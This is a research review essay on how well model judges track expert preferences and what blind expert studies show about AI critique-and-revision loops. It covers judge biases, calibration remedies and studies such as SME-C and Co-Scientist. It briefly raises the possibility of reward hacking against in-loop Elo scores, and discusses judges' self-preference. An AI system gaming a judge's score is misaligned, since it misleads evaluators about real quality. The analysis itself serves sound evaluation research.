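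Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests a stronger baseline, in which one extra call reads several independent drafts and writes the final answer from them. This provides the benefits of more computation and a second look at the text, without a written critique. To test Microsoft's Critique fairly, for example, researchers would give such a system the same two models, search tools and number of tokens, then ask specialists which reports they prefer.

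## How well model judges predict expert preferences

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, paid Rwandan clinicians about $9.17 for each medical answer they rated, roughly 75 times what the most expensive model judge in the study cost. Because expert ratings are so expensive, developers usually ask a model which of two open-ended answers is better. To stand in for an expert, the judge has to get the average difference between revised and single-pass answers about right, even if it misjudges some individual answers. Most tests of judges don't measure how well they estimate this difference.

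### What an agreement rate can hide

Researchers usually test a model judge by measuring how often it picks the same answer as people do. In the best-known early result, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark of chatbot conversations, as Soumik recounts in *Judging the Judges* (2026).

An invented example shows how an overall agreement rate can mislead. Experts and a model judge each compare the revised and single-pass answers to 100 questions. In 80 pairs, the revision clearly fixed or introduced a serious error, and the judge always agrees with the experts. In the other 20, which are close, the experts usually find the revision slightly worse, perhaps because it is wordier, but the judge always prefers it.

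| Type of pair | Pairs | Experts prefer revised | Judge prefers revised | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 80 | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| Close | 20 | 5 | 20 | 25% |
| All | 100 | 45 | 60 | 85% |

The judge's choices match the experts' on 85% of the pairs. But the judge's choices show a gain of 20 percentage points from revision (60 − 40), while the experts' show a loss of 10 (45 − 55).

Correcting for chance does not reveal the problem. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach by luck, given how often each prefers the revised answer:

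$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The agreement expected by chance is $p_e = 0.45 \times 0.60 + 0.55 \times 0.40 = 0.49$, so kappa is 0.71, which most researchers would call good, but kappa is zero in the 20 close pairs.

What distorts the result is the direction of the errors. Let $e_+$ be the share of pairs in which only the judge prefers the revised answer, and $e_-$ the share in which only the experts do. If nobody declares a tie,

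$$\text{judge gain} - \text{expert gain} = 2\,(e_+ - e_-).$$

In the example, $e_+$ is 0.15 and $e_-$ is zero, so the judge overstates the gain by 30 points. If the same number of errors had been split equally between the two directions, the rate of agreement would have been the same but the judge's estimate of the gain would have been exactly right. A fairly accurate judge can therefore get the sign of the gain wrong, while a mediocre judge whose errors cancel can estimate it well.

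Real agreement rates may also leave out many close pairs. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. Correcting for chance, which is their explanation, can account for only part of the gap, because if each answer wins about half the time, the correction turns 85% into 0.70. The rest probably comes from pairs that people called a tie, which the 85% excludes and kappa appears to include. On JudgeBench, which labels answers for objective correctness, most judges had a higher kappa than on MT-Bench, but six had a lower one. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.49 to 0.88, while GPT-4o fell from 0.45 to 0.31.

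People also find some pairs hard to tell apart. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) grouped items from three software studies by how much the human raters agreed. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. For summaries of code, overall alpha was between 0.50 and 0.75, depending on the criterion, but it was around zero or lower for the 3–12% of summaries on which all three raters gave different scores. For commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe a change, nearly half the items were in the most contested group, where alpha was 0.24 to 0.40.

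In the studies that He et al. re-examined, model judges sometimes seemed to match the typical human rating better than individual people did on contested items, meaning items whose raters gave scattered scores. He et al. show that selecting items this way can create that impression, because it guarantees some distance between each rater and the others but not between an outsider and those raters. When the researchers put a human rater in the judge's place, that person showed the same kind of advantage on contested code summaries. Over all items, the best judge from each original study did worse than a comparable human rater, and using Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 as judges brought no consistent improvement. The human raters included volunteers and computer science students, so the results don't show how model judges compare with senior engineers.

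If experts cannot agree on which response in a pair is better, there is no expert preference for the judge to predict. A gain measured by the judge would mean little if it came mostly from such pairs, even if statistically significant.

### The features that revision changes

Model judges are likely to err in favour of revised answers because revision tends to change features that sway them. A reviser that fills gaps adds text, and one that tries to clarify an answer often adds headings and lists. If the reviser and generator are different models, the answer also takes on some of the reviser's style. Because drafts are written before revisions, a carelessly designed evaluation may always show the judge the draft first.

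Studies from 2023 and 2024 established the main biases of model judges, which favoured longer answers more than people did, preferred their own outputs, and changed their verdicts with the order of the answers (summarised in Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*). In the studies that Norman and colleagues cite, swapping the order changed 25% to 50% of verdicts.

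The effect of length on current judges seems to depend on what the extra words contain. Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers with empty words and had judges choose again. GPT-3.5 Turbo was biased toward the padded answer, but all five of their 2026 judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, were biased against it.

Soumik had judges compare answers with versions that were nearly three times as long but should have been no better. Llama 3.3 70B preferred the longer version by 44 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40, but GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter version by 12. Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. Those judges included the same Llama model, so the test material and the way length bias is measured seem to matter as much as the judge. *On the Role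 of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found no length bias in one of four judges and warns that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide such differences.

Judges find it harder to discount extra information than padding. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that model judges of answers about images favoured the more informative answer, even when it was wrong. When informativeness was misleading in half the cases, their accuracy was only slightly better than guessing. A similar preference would be a serious problem in a critique loop if the reviser invented the details that the critic asked for.

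Formatting may matter even more than length. Soumik presented the same content as plain prose and in Markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headings, bold text and lists. On 30 such pairs, four of five judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. Two people who compared the same pairs chose it 57% of the time on average. That is well below the first four judges, although two people are a tiny sample. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and some have probably improved since. However, Lukassen and colleagues had answers rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and found that tone still affected judges from 2026. Part of that effect may be legitimate, since an angry explanation of a maths problem can also be less clear.

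Position bias has shrunk the most. Lukassen and colleagues counted the verdicts that changed when two answers swapped places, beyond those that changed when the judge saw the same prompt again. The figure was 37% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% for GPT-4o, but no more than 6% for any 2026 judge. Older models still show this bias when the answers are similar. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) made four judges choose between summaries of similar length and content, with no ties allowed. Swapping the order reversed 24% of verdicts for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. The judges mostly favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt.

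Repeating a comparison in the same order won't reveal a judge's position bias. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts on repeated runs but chose the response in one position about 63% of the time.

There is also direct evidence that irrelevant features mostly reverse close decisions. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight models that return a probability for each answer instead of writing a verdict. In all but two of the tests, irrelevant changes reversed 30% of the verdicts with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9.

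Self-preference is harder to measure, because a judge may favour its own family's answers when they really are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that simple comparisons can confuse self-preference with real differences in quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addressed this by comparing how judges from inside and outside a family ranked the same medical answers, and still found self-preference. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, judges were slightly more lenient toward their own families after a statistical adjustment for quality and strictness, but the order of the models stayed about the same.

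When the same model writes and revises a response, both versions share much of its style, so a judge's self-preference should partly cancel out. The risk of bias is greater when the judge is related to the model that revised the response but not to the one that wrote it.

### Judges against experts

The most striking failure of a model judge comes from *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a blind comparison of literature reviews. The study recruited 105 people who had experience writing AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. Each expert saw two anonymous drafts in random order and chose the better one on coverage, support for claims, structure, research suggestions and overall usefulness. Across about 3,000 judgments, human drafts ranked first on every criterion. On overall usefulness, AI systems won 23% of their decisive comparisons with human drafts.

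The researchers then had an open model, Qwen3-235B, judge 500 of the comparisons. They converted both sets of verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. The ratings for overall usefulness were:

| Writer | Rating from experts | Rating from the Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,669 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,449 | 2,490 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1,286 | 2,096 |
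| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,136 | 1,068 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 1,117 | 1,370 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 874 | 761 |
| Qwen3-235B | 836 | 923 |
| Grok 4 | 799 | 521 |
| GLM 4.6 | 434 | 251 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 | 165 |

The experts' ratings predict that a human draft will beat one from GPT-5.2 about 78% of the time, whereas the model judge's ratings predict that it will practically never win.

A bias against human writing matters less for evaluating critique pipelines, because revised and single-pass answers are both AI-written and the bias would largely cancel out. When the human drafts are excluded, the judge and the experts rank the nine AI systems in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97. (The paper reports 0.467 for all ten writers, although the ratings in the table give 0.64.)

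The judge's ranking differs from the experts' only in the order of two neighbouring pairs, both of which the experts had rated as close. In both swaps, the judge, itself a Qwen model, ranks a Qwen system higher than the experts did. This is consistent with self-preference, though two swaps are weak evidence for it. Disagreements over close pairs matter for judging refinement because two versions of one answer will usually be closer in quality than most of these nine systems are.

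The judge agreed with the experts on individual comparisons much less than the ranking of the AI systems suggests. On overall usefulness, its agreement with the experts scored 0.606, compared with 0.861 between experts. This gap overstates how much worse the judge did, because the judge could earn only half a point whenever the experts called a tie or rejected both drafts. Qwen3-235B and another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with each other at a rate of 0.747, so agreement among judges is poor evidence that they agree with experts. On support for claims and on research suggestions, the experts agreed with each other at a rate of only 0.556.

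In a Rwandan study, Williams and colleagues had six clinicians and five model judges rate answers to questions from community health workers. Other clinicians and five AI models had written the answers. The 11 criteria included medical consensus, missing information, irrelevant content and the risk of harm. A judge counted as matching the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs on a five-point scale. Claude Opus 4.1 matched them on four of the 11 criteria and Gemini 2.5 Pro on one. All the judges gave nearly every answer full marks for avoiding demographic bias, while the clinicians saw problems in some.

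A judge that is uniformly harsh or lenient can still measure a gain accurately, so failing this test does not disqualify it. How length affects its ratings matters more. With each standard-deviation increase in length, the odds of a higher rating rose by a factor of 1.20 for both the clinicians and GPT-5, 2.57 for Claude and 3.38 for Gemini. The model judges had instructions not to let length influence them. GPT-5 might therefore be the better choice for comparing a short draft with a longer revision, even though its average scores were much too low and Claude's were the closest to the clinicians'.

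The clinicians are also an imperfect standard. They were general practitioners with three to five years' experience, and they discussed their scores to settle large disagreements. Agreement between pairs of clinicians averaged a kappa of only 0.32, compared with 0.22 between judges and clinicians. The clinicians were also much more likely to give high ratings to answers written by people. Williams and colleagues call this a bias, but the local clinicians' answers may have suited Rwandan conditions better.

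*ERQA-Plus* (Yang and Fernando, 2026) used a generator, a critic and a reviser to write multiple-choice questions, rather than answers, about images from robots' cameras. The critic's average score rose with every round of revision. On a sample of 300 items, scores from Gemini 3 Pro, the critic in the loop, had a correlation of 0.42 with human ratings, compared with 0.18 for Qwen3-VL-32B. Even a correlation of 0.42 means that Gemini's scores explain less than a fifth of the variation in human ratings. People may have seen some improvement too, but the rise in the critic's scores can't establish that, and the comparison did not follow human ratings from round to round.

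### What the remedies fix

Defenders of model judges reply that developers can correct many of these faults. Several remedies do work, each on a fairly specific problem.

To reduce position bias, a developer can show the judge each pair in both orders and allow ties. Zarei and colleagues found that allowing ties, and asking the judge to reflect on each criterion before deciding, reduced disagreements between the two orders by 44% to 65% in every setting. A more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate, however. Soumik, who did test agreement with people, found that using both orders, a rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench by 11.5 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 7.5 points and reached 71% agreement, the highest of any judge in the study. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small enough that they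 could be due to chance.

The Rwandan results show that controlling for length takes more than telling the judge to ignore it. Zarei and colleagues had the summarising models rewrite each summary until its word count, measured by a program, was acceptable. The longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons before this step and 57% afterwards. Some of the original preference may have been reasonable, since a longer summary can cover more of the article. Similarly, cutting a revised answer to the length of the draft removes an unfair advantage, but it may also remove a useful paragraph added in response to the critique.

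Judges from other model families seem to work better against self-preference than simpler precautions do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the bias was no weaker without a rubric, and it hardly changed when the judges knew which model had written each answer, so hiding the names would not have helped much.

Combining judges into a panel does less to correct faults that the judges share. Averaging can offset Gemini's leniency with GPT-5's harshness, but no weighting can reveal demographic bias that none of the judges detected. Williams and colleagues combined their five judges in three ways. The best panel matched the clinicians on five criteria, one more than Claude alone, even though the researchers had chosen its weights to fit the clinicians' scores. A panel with equal weights matched them on only one.

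Giving the judge the source material helps much more with factual errors. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that searched for the cost of adding a second floor to a house and replied that its sources did not give one. The reply looked suitably cautious, and a judge that saw nothing else passed it all three times. When the same judge could also see the retrieved passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

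On a benchmark of claims with source documents, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.57 to 0.59 without the source and 0.78 to 0.80 with it, where 0.5 is chance. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but without the source it did worse than the weakest judge that had it. When the task was to check news summaries, giving the judge a correct reference summary along with the article removed most of the benefit of the article, perhaps because the judge treated harmless differences from the reference as errors.

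A critic that lacks the same information can make answers worse. In another test by Kumar and colleagues, a model's answers initially met 84% of the requirements in the instructions. That share fell to 70% after revisions based on feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions, but rose to 87% when the model received only a request to revise. Kumar and colleagues work for Hosho, an AI company. Fewer than half of the predictions they recorded in advance met their targets, but these comparisons do not depend on the theory behind the predictions.

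Of these remedies, only calibration on expert labels directly targets expert preferences. For each new pair of literature reviews, Zhao and colleagues gave the judge several similar pairs with the experts' verdicts on them. They also gave it examples of research gaps from human reviews. This raised the Qwen judge's rank correlation with the experts from 0.467 to 0.792. Random examples raised it only to 0.634, so the choice of examples mattered. Stronger models started with higher correlations and still improved, GPT-5.4 from 0.770 to 0.952 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.809 to 0.976.

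These results suggest that a modest number of expert labels can make a judge much more useful. But the Qwen judge's ranking errors mainly involved human drafts. Its examples may have mainly taught it to stop scoring those drafts too low, which would do little to improve comparisons between two AI answers. The calibration data also came from drafts that no loop had revised to satisfy this judge. Once a critic gives advice based on the calibrated judge's preferences, the developer needs new expert labels on the revised answers to know whether the calibration still holds.

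## What experts found when they compared revised and unrevised answers

Very few published studies have used blind expert review to compare revised and unrevised answers. In *MCQG-SRefine*, Yao, Parashar and colleagues (2024) had medical experts compare exam questions from a GPT-4 critique loop with questions GPT-4 had written without one. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) ran a larger blind test on financial briefs, but their critiques drew on the comments and votes of finance professionals.

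Several other studies come close to a blind expert comparison of revised and unrevised answers. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and *A Multi-Agent System for Feedback Quality Assurance* (Bulut and Walsh, 2026) had experts check the output of a critique loop, apparently without hiding where it came from. Two Google systems also have some expert support: the medical model AMIE, in *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* (2024), and the hypothesis generator in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025). *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Cheon, 2026) and *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) report blind comparisons of health assistants that divide the work among agents but have no critic.

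| Study | Who wrote the critique | Compared with | Who judged | Blind? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-4, on its own drafts | GPT-4 without the loop | Two medical experts, with a third to settle disagreements | Yes | Experts preferred the revised question in 72.5% of pairs and the other in 17.5% |
| Ling and colleagues | Finance professionals, or a model that knew their votes | The original brief | 100 other finance professionals | Yes | Mean rating rose from 6.87 to about 7.3 out of 10 |
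| Wang and colleagues | OpenAI's o3, with the source case | o3 without a critic | Physicians | Not reported | Pass rate rose from 84.5% to 93.0% |
| Bulut and Walsh | Specialised agents | A single agent, on the system's own criteria | Experts, who reviewed flagged and revised cases | Probably not | Experts mostly agreed with the system but doubted the value of some edits |
| *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* | AMIE, after a web search | AMIE with other combinations of methods | One cardiologist, on five patients | Unclear | Preferred the version with examples, search and self-critique |
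| Gottweis and colleagues | Co-Scientist's own agents | Other models | Biomedical experts, on 11 problems | Yes | Co-Scientist had the best average rank |
| Kim and colleagues | Nobody | One agent instead of several | Two quality-assurance staff | Yes | Preferred several agents in 66.7% and 68.3% of pairs |
| Guan and colleagues | Nobody | Physicians' replies to patients | 16 physicians | Yes | All four versions of the system scored higher than the physicians |

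### GPT-4 as its own critic

Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 turn summaries of patients' cases into questions for the US medical licensing exam. Each has a patient description, the question itself, the right answer and several wrong ones. GPT-4 wrote these parts one at a time, using existing exam questions as examples. It then tried to answer its own question, criticised and scored every part, and rewrote the question, repeating these steps until the scores passed a fixed threshold. The criteria included whether the description gave away the answer and whether the wrong options were plausible.

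In one of the paper's examples, the description in GPT-4's unrevised question was full of irrelevant details and contained the answer, and the options did not share a format. The revised question had none of these problems. Such faults are easy to describe in a rule, and the critic's prompts, which medical experts helped write from the exam's official guidelines, contained many rules.

Two medical experts then compared the loop's questions with ones GPT-4 had written from the same inputs. They did not know which method had produced each question, and the order was random. They agreed on 87.5% of the pairs (a kappa of 0.67), and a third expert led discussions to reach a final verdict on each pair. The experts preferred the revised question in 72.5% of pairs and the other in 17.5%, and called the rest ties, which is an expert gain of 55 percentage points. Those percentages imply at least 40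 pairs, and even with only 40, a gap this wide would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.0003).

The questions also became harder, as the researchers intended. When human experts chose the topics, the loop cut the number of easy questions by 80% and quadrupled the number of hard ones, according to the experts' classification.

This is the clearest evidence that an unaided model critic can improve answers in experts' judgment. The only close parallel is the essay experiment, where GPT-4's later revisions also improved the essays somewhat. Both results may have little bearing on current models, whose first drafts are much better.

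The comparison with plain GPT-4 also tests the loop as a whole. GPT-4 used many more calls on a revised question than on a plain one, including a call in which it answered the question. The comparison cannot show whether the experts would also have preferred the revised question to the best of several drafts. If the plain version was written all at once, some of the gain may come from writing the question in parts.

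A GPT-4 judge preferred the revised questions in 80% of pairs and the plain ones in 20%, a gain of 60 points that is very close to the expert gain. However, the researchers had tuned the judge to these experts, and an untuned judge might not have come so close. When the judge used the critic's own criteria, it agreed poorly with the experts. The researchers then ranked 30 criteria by how well each tracked the experts' verdicts and kept ten, which raised agreement (kappa) from 0.23 to 0.54.

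GPT-4 revised its questions to satisfy the critic's criteria, which were a weak guide to what the experts preferred, but the experts liked the revised questions much better. Revising toward a flawed score can therefore improve an answer, at least when the draft has obvious faults to fix.

### Finance professionals and business briefs

Ling and colleagues at Microsoft wanted good reference answers for testing AI-written business briefs, without paying experts to write the answers. Their method, SME-C (subject matter expert critique), asks experts only to comment on answers. Three chatbots answered 520 questions about listed companies, such as how a firm's strategy had changed. Then 411 finance professionals chose the best of the three answers to each question they saw, and said what they liked about it and what they would improve.

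A model revised the answers in two ways. *Critique-based* revision followed a summary of the professionals' comments. *Vote-based* revision used only their votes, so the model had to infer what to improve. Both prompts told the model to stay within 20% of the original length.

For the blind test, the researchers picked the 50 questions with the strongest agreement about the best answer. They showed that answer and its two revisions, unlabelled and in random order, to 100 new finance professionals. Each person rated all three versions for five questions on a scale from 1 to 10.

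| | Original | Critique-based | Vote-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 6.87 | 7.33 | 7.29 |
| Median rating | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Questions on which it had the highest mean rating | 18 | 22 | 10 |

The median score rose from 7 to 8, but the mean rose by less than half a point, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The median overstates the improvement because reviewers could give only whole numbers.

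The results are even less favourable to revision when counted by question. The original came first on 18 of the 50 questions, slightly more than the 16 or 17 expected if all three versions were equally good. The revised briefs have a higher average because their gains on some questions were larger than their losses on others. On more than half of the questions, the raters were essentially split over which version was best.

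The statistical analysis overstates the strength of the evidence. The researchers report a highly significant difference between the versions, F(2, 998) = 9.62, p = 0.0001. The 998 degrees of freedom show that they treated the 500 sets of ratings as coming from 500 different people, but 100 people gave five sets each. Each question also received about ten sets. As with a panel of reviewers whose errors are correlated, the variance of the average gain increases by a factor of about $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is here the number of sets per person or question and $\rho$ is the correlation between gains within each group.

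The reported differences between the original and each revision would remain statistically significant if the variance were up to roughly three times as large. With five sets per person, ratings by the same person would need a correlation above 0.5 to make the result non-significant, which seems unlikely. With ten sets per question, a correlation of about 0.23 between ratings of the same question would be enough, and that is quite plausible given how much the gains varied between questions. So repeated ratings by the same person are probably not a serious problem, but the evidence that revision would help on new questions is weaker than the p-values suggest.

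#### Weak briefs improved and strong ones got worse

Revision mainly helped weak answers, some of which improved by as much as 4 points. Scores hardly changed for answers originally rated around 7 or 8, and those rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average. Ling and colleagues say the losses occurred because revision restructured good answers unnecessarily and made them less specific. They recommend revising only answers below a quality threshold.

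Across the 50 questions, the higher an original answer was rated, the less it tended to gain from revision, with a correlation of −0.90. This would be expected if the critic prompts changes even when an answer has no important flaws, but part of the pattern is a statistical artefact. An original that happens to get unusually high ratings will tend to beat any other version, even an equally good one. Because the gain is calculated by subtracting the original's rating, two unrelated sets of ratings with the same spread would give a correlation of −0.71. The observed correlation is stronger, so some of the effect is probably real. A cleaner test would have one group of people identify the strong originals and a different group compare them with the revisions.

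Results also varied by subject. On financial performance, which accounted for 209 of the 500 sets of ratings, the mean rating rose from 6.75 to 7.48 with critique-based revision and to 7.34 with vote-based revision. On compliance and regulation, it fell from 7.73 to 7.22 with critique-based revision and to 7.32 with vote-based revision. The compliance figures come from only 37 sets of ratings. Compliance also had the strongest original answers of any subject, so the drop may again reflect how strong the originals were.

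Revision helped, for example, on a question about T-Mobile's average profit margin over five years. In the first round, all nine professionals had chosen the same answer, which put the figures in a table. Ten new people rated that answer 5.7 on average and the critique-based revision 8.3. A finance director who preferred the revision said it explained what had driven the changes at T-Mobile rather than in the industry. This is a substantive improvement, although a model might invent details in an explanation of that kind.

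#### How much the critique contributed

The study does not test a critic working alone. The vote-based version comes closest to such a test because the model received no written comments. Its prompt said that people had chosen the answer over two others, and told the model to strengthen it with knowledge and good practice from the field. These revisions scored almost the same as those that followed the professionals' comments (p = 0.70).

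That result has at least two possible explanations. The model may have found the important faults by itself, or the raters may have liked any competent rewrite, in which case the critique mattered little. The study did not include a version rewritten without feedback, which would have helped to separate these explanations. Both kinds of revision could also borrow material from the two losing answers, which other chatbots had written. And because the paper doesn't name the models, readers can't rule out that part of the gain came from a reviser that was stronger than the original writers.

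The researchers recruited "semi-expert" raters, who regularly read or wrote business briefs but were not specialists in every question they saw. Critique-based revision raised scores by 0.53 points among raters who said a question was relevant to their job, and by 0.29 among those who said it was not. One might expect the opposite if the gain were mostly polish that impressed outsiders.

The raters could not check many facts. They spent a median of 21 minutes on five questions, or about four minutes per question to read and rate three briefs. The researchers recommend the method for judging how useful and well presented a brief is, and advise checking figures separately when they have to be exact. The ratings are therefore good evidence that finance professionals found the revised briefs somewhat more useful, but much weaker evidence that the briefs were more accurate.

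### Critics with a source or a checklist

Wang and colleagues used a critique loop to write exam questions for a benchmark that tests medical models. The generator, o3, turned a published case report into three to six linked multiple-choice questions that follow a patient from the first visit to later treatment. Another copy of o3 compared the questions with the report, checked that a test-taker would have enough information to answer, and judged whether they were hard enough. The generator then rewrote the whole set, and the process repeated until the critic found no errors and considered more than 60% of the questions hard enough. The system discarded any set that still failed after ten rounds.

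The researchers compared several versions of this process on 200 case reports.

| Method | Passed by physicians, % | Trivial questions, % | Cost per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians wrote the questions | 92.5 | 38.5 | $4,534 |
| Generator alone | 84.5 | 16.5 | $35 |
| Generator and critic | 93.0 | 5.5 | $222 |
| Generator, critic and a further model check | 89.5 | 5.5 | $244 |

If each report counts once, the critic raised the number of passing sets from 169 to 186. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.007). Both the critic and the generator received the full case report, so the critic had no extra source. The discarded sets cannot explain much of the gain either, since the system discarded only 58 of 2,150 sets in the full run.

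The paper does not report that the physicians were blind to how each set had been written. Their expectations had less room to influence the verdict than they would on a question of taste, because the physicians checked the facts against the case report and decided whether a test-taker could work out the answer. But the second task still takes judgement, and a physician who knew that a critic had approved a set might have looked at it less closely.

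The last row of the table shows that the pass rate depends on how the questions are reviewed. In that version, another copy of o3 checked the questions and gave the physicians notes with evidence from the case report, and the pass rate fell from 93.0% to 89.5%. Wang and colleagues interpret the drop as the result of a stricter review, because the notes helped physicians notice subtle flaws. If so, physicians without the notes had been passing some flawed questions. The notes might also have lowered the generator's 84.5% pass rate, by a larger or smaller amount, so the size of the critic's contribution is uncertain.

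The fall in trivial questions is easier to trust because it did not depend on the physicians' opinions. A question counted as trivial if three weaker models all answered it correctly. Those models could also get a question wrong because it was faulty, but the pass rate rose at the same time, so faults are unlikely to be the main reason for the fall. Physicians separately reviewed 23 cases in which adding the critic had made trivial material harder. They usually said that the new version required more steps of reasoning or had more believable wrong answers.

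This setting favours a critic because the draft has definite errors, the source is available, and the critic checks for much the same things as the physicians. The results are good evidence that a second look catches mistakes in such cases. But the critic made the process about six times as expensive, and the researchers did not include an equal-compute baseline.

Bulut and Walsh used seven agents to evaluate and revise written feedback for people who had taken an assessment of professional skills. The system checks each piece of feedback against a list of six criteria rather than a source, revises any that fail, and repeats. It approved 99.0% of 841 records within three rounds, and the average score was 5.99 out of 6.

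That near-perfect score comes from the system's own six criteria. A single-agent baseline did about as well on five of them. On the other, whether the feedback addressed the reader as "you", the baseline met the standard in only 32.1% of records, while the full system met it in all of them. The baseline also referred 68.0% of records to a human, almost exactly the share that failed this criterion. Most of the advantage of seven agents over one may therefore have come from wording that a better prompt could probably fix.

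The researchers tested the critic by deliberately damaging 180 records. It detected 80% to 100% of the violations, depending on the criterion. The system corrected every violation it detected and raised no false alarms.

Experts then reviewed cases that the system had flagged and revised. They largely agreed with its judgements, but noted that some corrections, particularly to punctuation, were unlikely to make much difference to a student's understanding. The experts seem to have been checking the system's decisions rather than choosing between two versions, so their review can't be used to measure an expert gain. It does show how a judge gain can exceed an expert gain, since an answer can lose a point on a checklist for either a missing comma or misleading advice, while an expert may care only about the advice.

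### AMIE and Co-Scientist

Google has used self-critique in several versions of AMIE. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), the first paper on the system, reports that in simulated consultations, an automatic evaluator preferred the dialogue after one round of critique more often than the original. In tests against medical specialists, the evaluator agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. But those tests compared AMIE's consultations with ones by primary care physicians, which probably differ more than two versions of the same AMIE consultation do.

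The cardiology study, *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise*, did include an expert comparison of methods. AMIE assessed five patients using various combinations of worked examples, web search and self-critique, and a specialist cardiologist preferred the responses produced with all three. In that version, AMIE drafted an assessment using four example cases, searched for relevant guidelines, and then criticised and revised its draft.

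This was a sensible way to choose a design, but five patients and one cardiologist are far too few to show that the critique helped. The winning method also gave AMIE new information from its search, so any improvement may have come from the guidelines it found. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) has the same problem, because it used a similar sequence of draft, search, critique and revision on 100 descriptions of eye cases.

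Co-Scientist, which Gottweis and colleagues built on Gemini, is a much larger system. Some agents propose research hypotheses, others criticise or rewrite them, and a ranking agent compares them in a tournament that produces Elo ratings and feedback for the other agents. Across 203 research goals, hypotheses produced late in a run had higher Elo ratings than early ones, with no sign of a plateau.

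These ratings come from a judge inside the loop, the kind of score the essay experiment gives most reason to doubt. The researchers point out that the system does not directly optimise for Elo, but later hypotheses benefit from information about what won earlier comparisons, so reward hacking is still possible.

The blind expert evaluation was much smaller, covering only 11 biomedical problems. Experts rated hypotheses from Co-Scientist and other models on a five-point scale. Co-Scientist scored highest, averaging 3.64 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. It also had the best average rank, but that rank was 2.36, so it was often not the experts' first choice. The paper's error bars show "probable errors", which cover only about the middle half of the likely values. A conventional 95% interval would be almost three times as wide, so Co-Scientist's lead is less certain than the charts suggest.

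The experts compared Co-Scientist's hypotheses with those of other models, not with its own earlier ones, so their ratings cannot show whether the rise in Elo reflected better hypotheses. Co-Scientist also had web search and far more computation than the other models. Newer reasoning models such as o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1 were competitive in the tournament while using much less computation.

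In another part of the study, biomedical experts wrote their best guesses for 15 difficult research goals, and Co-Scientist then tried to improve them. The ratings of the revised ideas rose over time, but these were again Elo ratings, and the researchers call the finding preliminary. Specialists could have tested the improvement directly by comparing each original guess with its revision, without knowing which was which.

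Laboratory experiments supported some of Co-Scientist's proposals, including new uses of existing drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia cells. This is better evidence of quality than any rating. But the experiments tested proposals that the system had already refined, and human experts took part in the process. They show that the complete system can produce useful ideas, but not how much repeated critique contributes to them.

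### Blind tests of systems without a critic

Kim and colleagues studied a Korean assistant that explains the results of health checkups. A user might ask it to review a blood pressure trend, say whether it is worrying and suggest lifestyle changes. The multi-agent version sends each part of the question to a specialised agent and merges the answers. No agent critiques a draft, so the study does not test critique directly, but it allows an unusually clear comparison of human and model preferences.

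Two human evaluators compared pairs of answers to 120 questions without knowing which version had written each answer. They preferred the multi-agent answer in 66.7% and 68.3% of pairs, and agreed with each other on 110 of the 120. Four model judges preferred it in 65.0% to 72.2% of pairs. The model judges agreed with the evaluators on 73% to 90% of individual questions, but the disagreements mostly cancelled out, so the overall preference rates were similar.

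The two evaluators were quality-assurance specialists at the company that developed the system, and had no clinical training. They could tell whether an answer addressed every part of a question, but would have been less able to judge whether the medical advice was sound.

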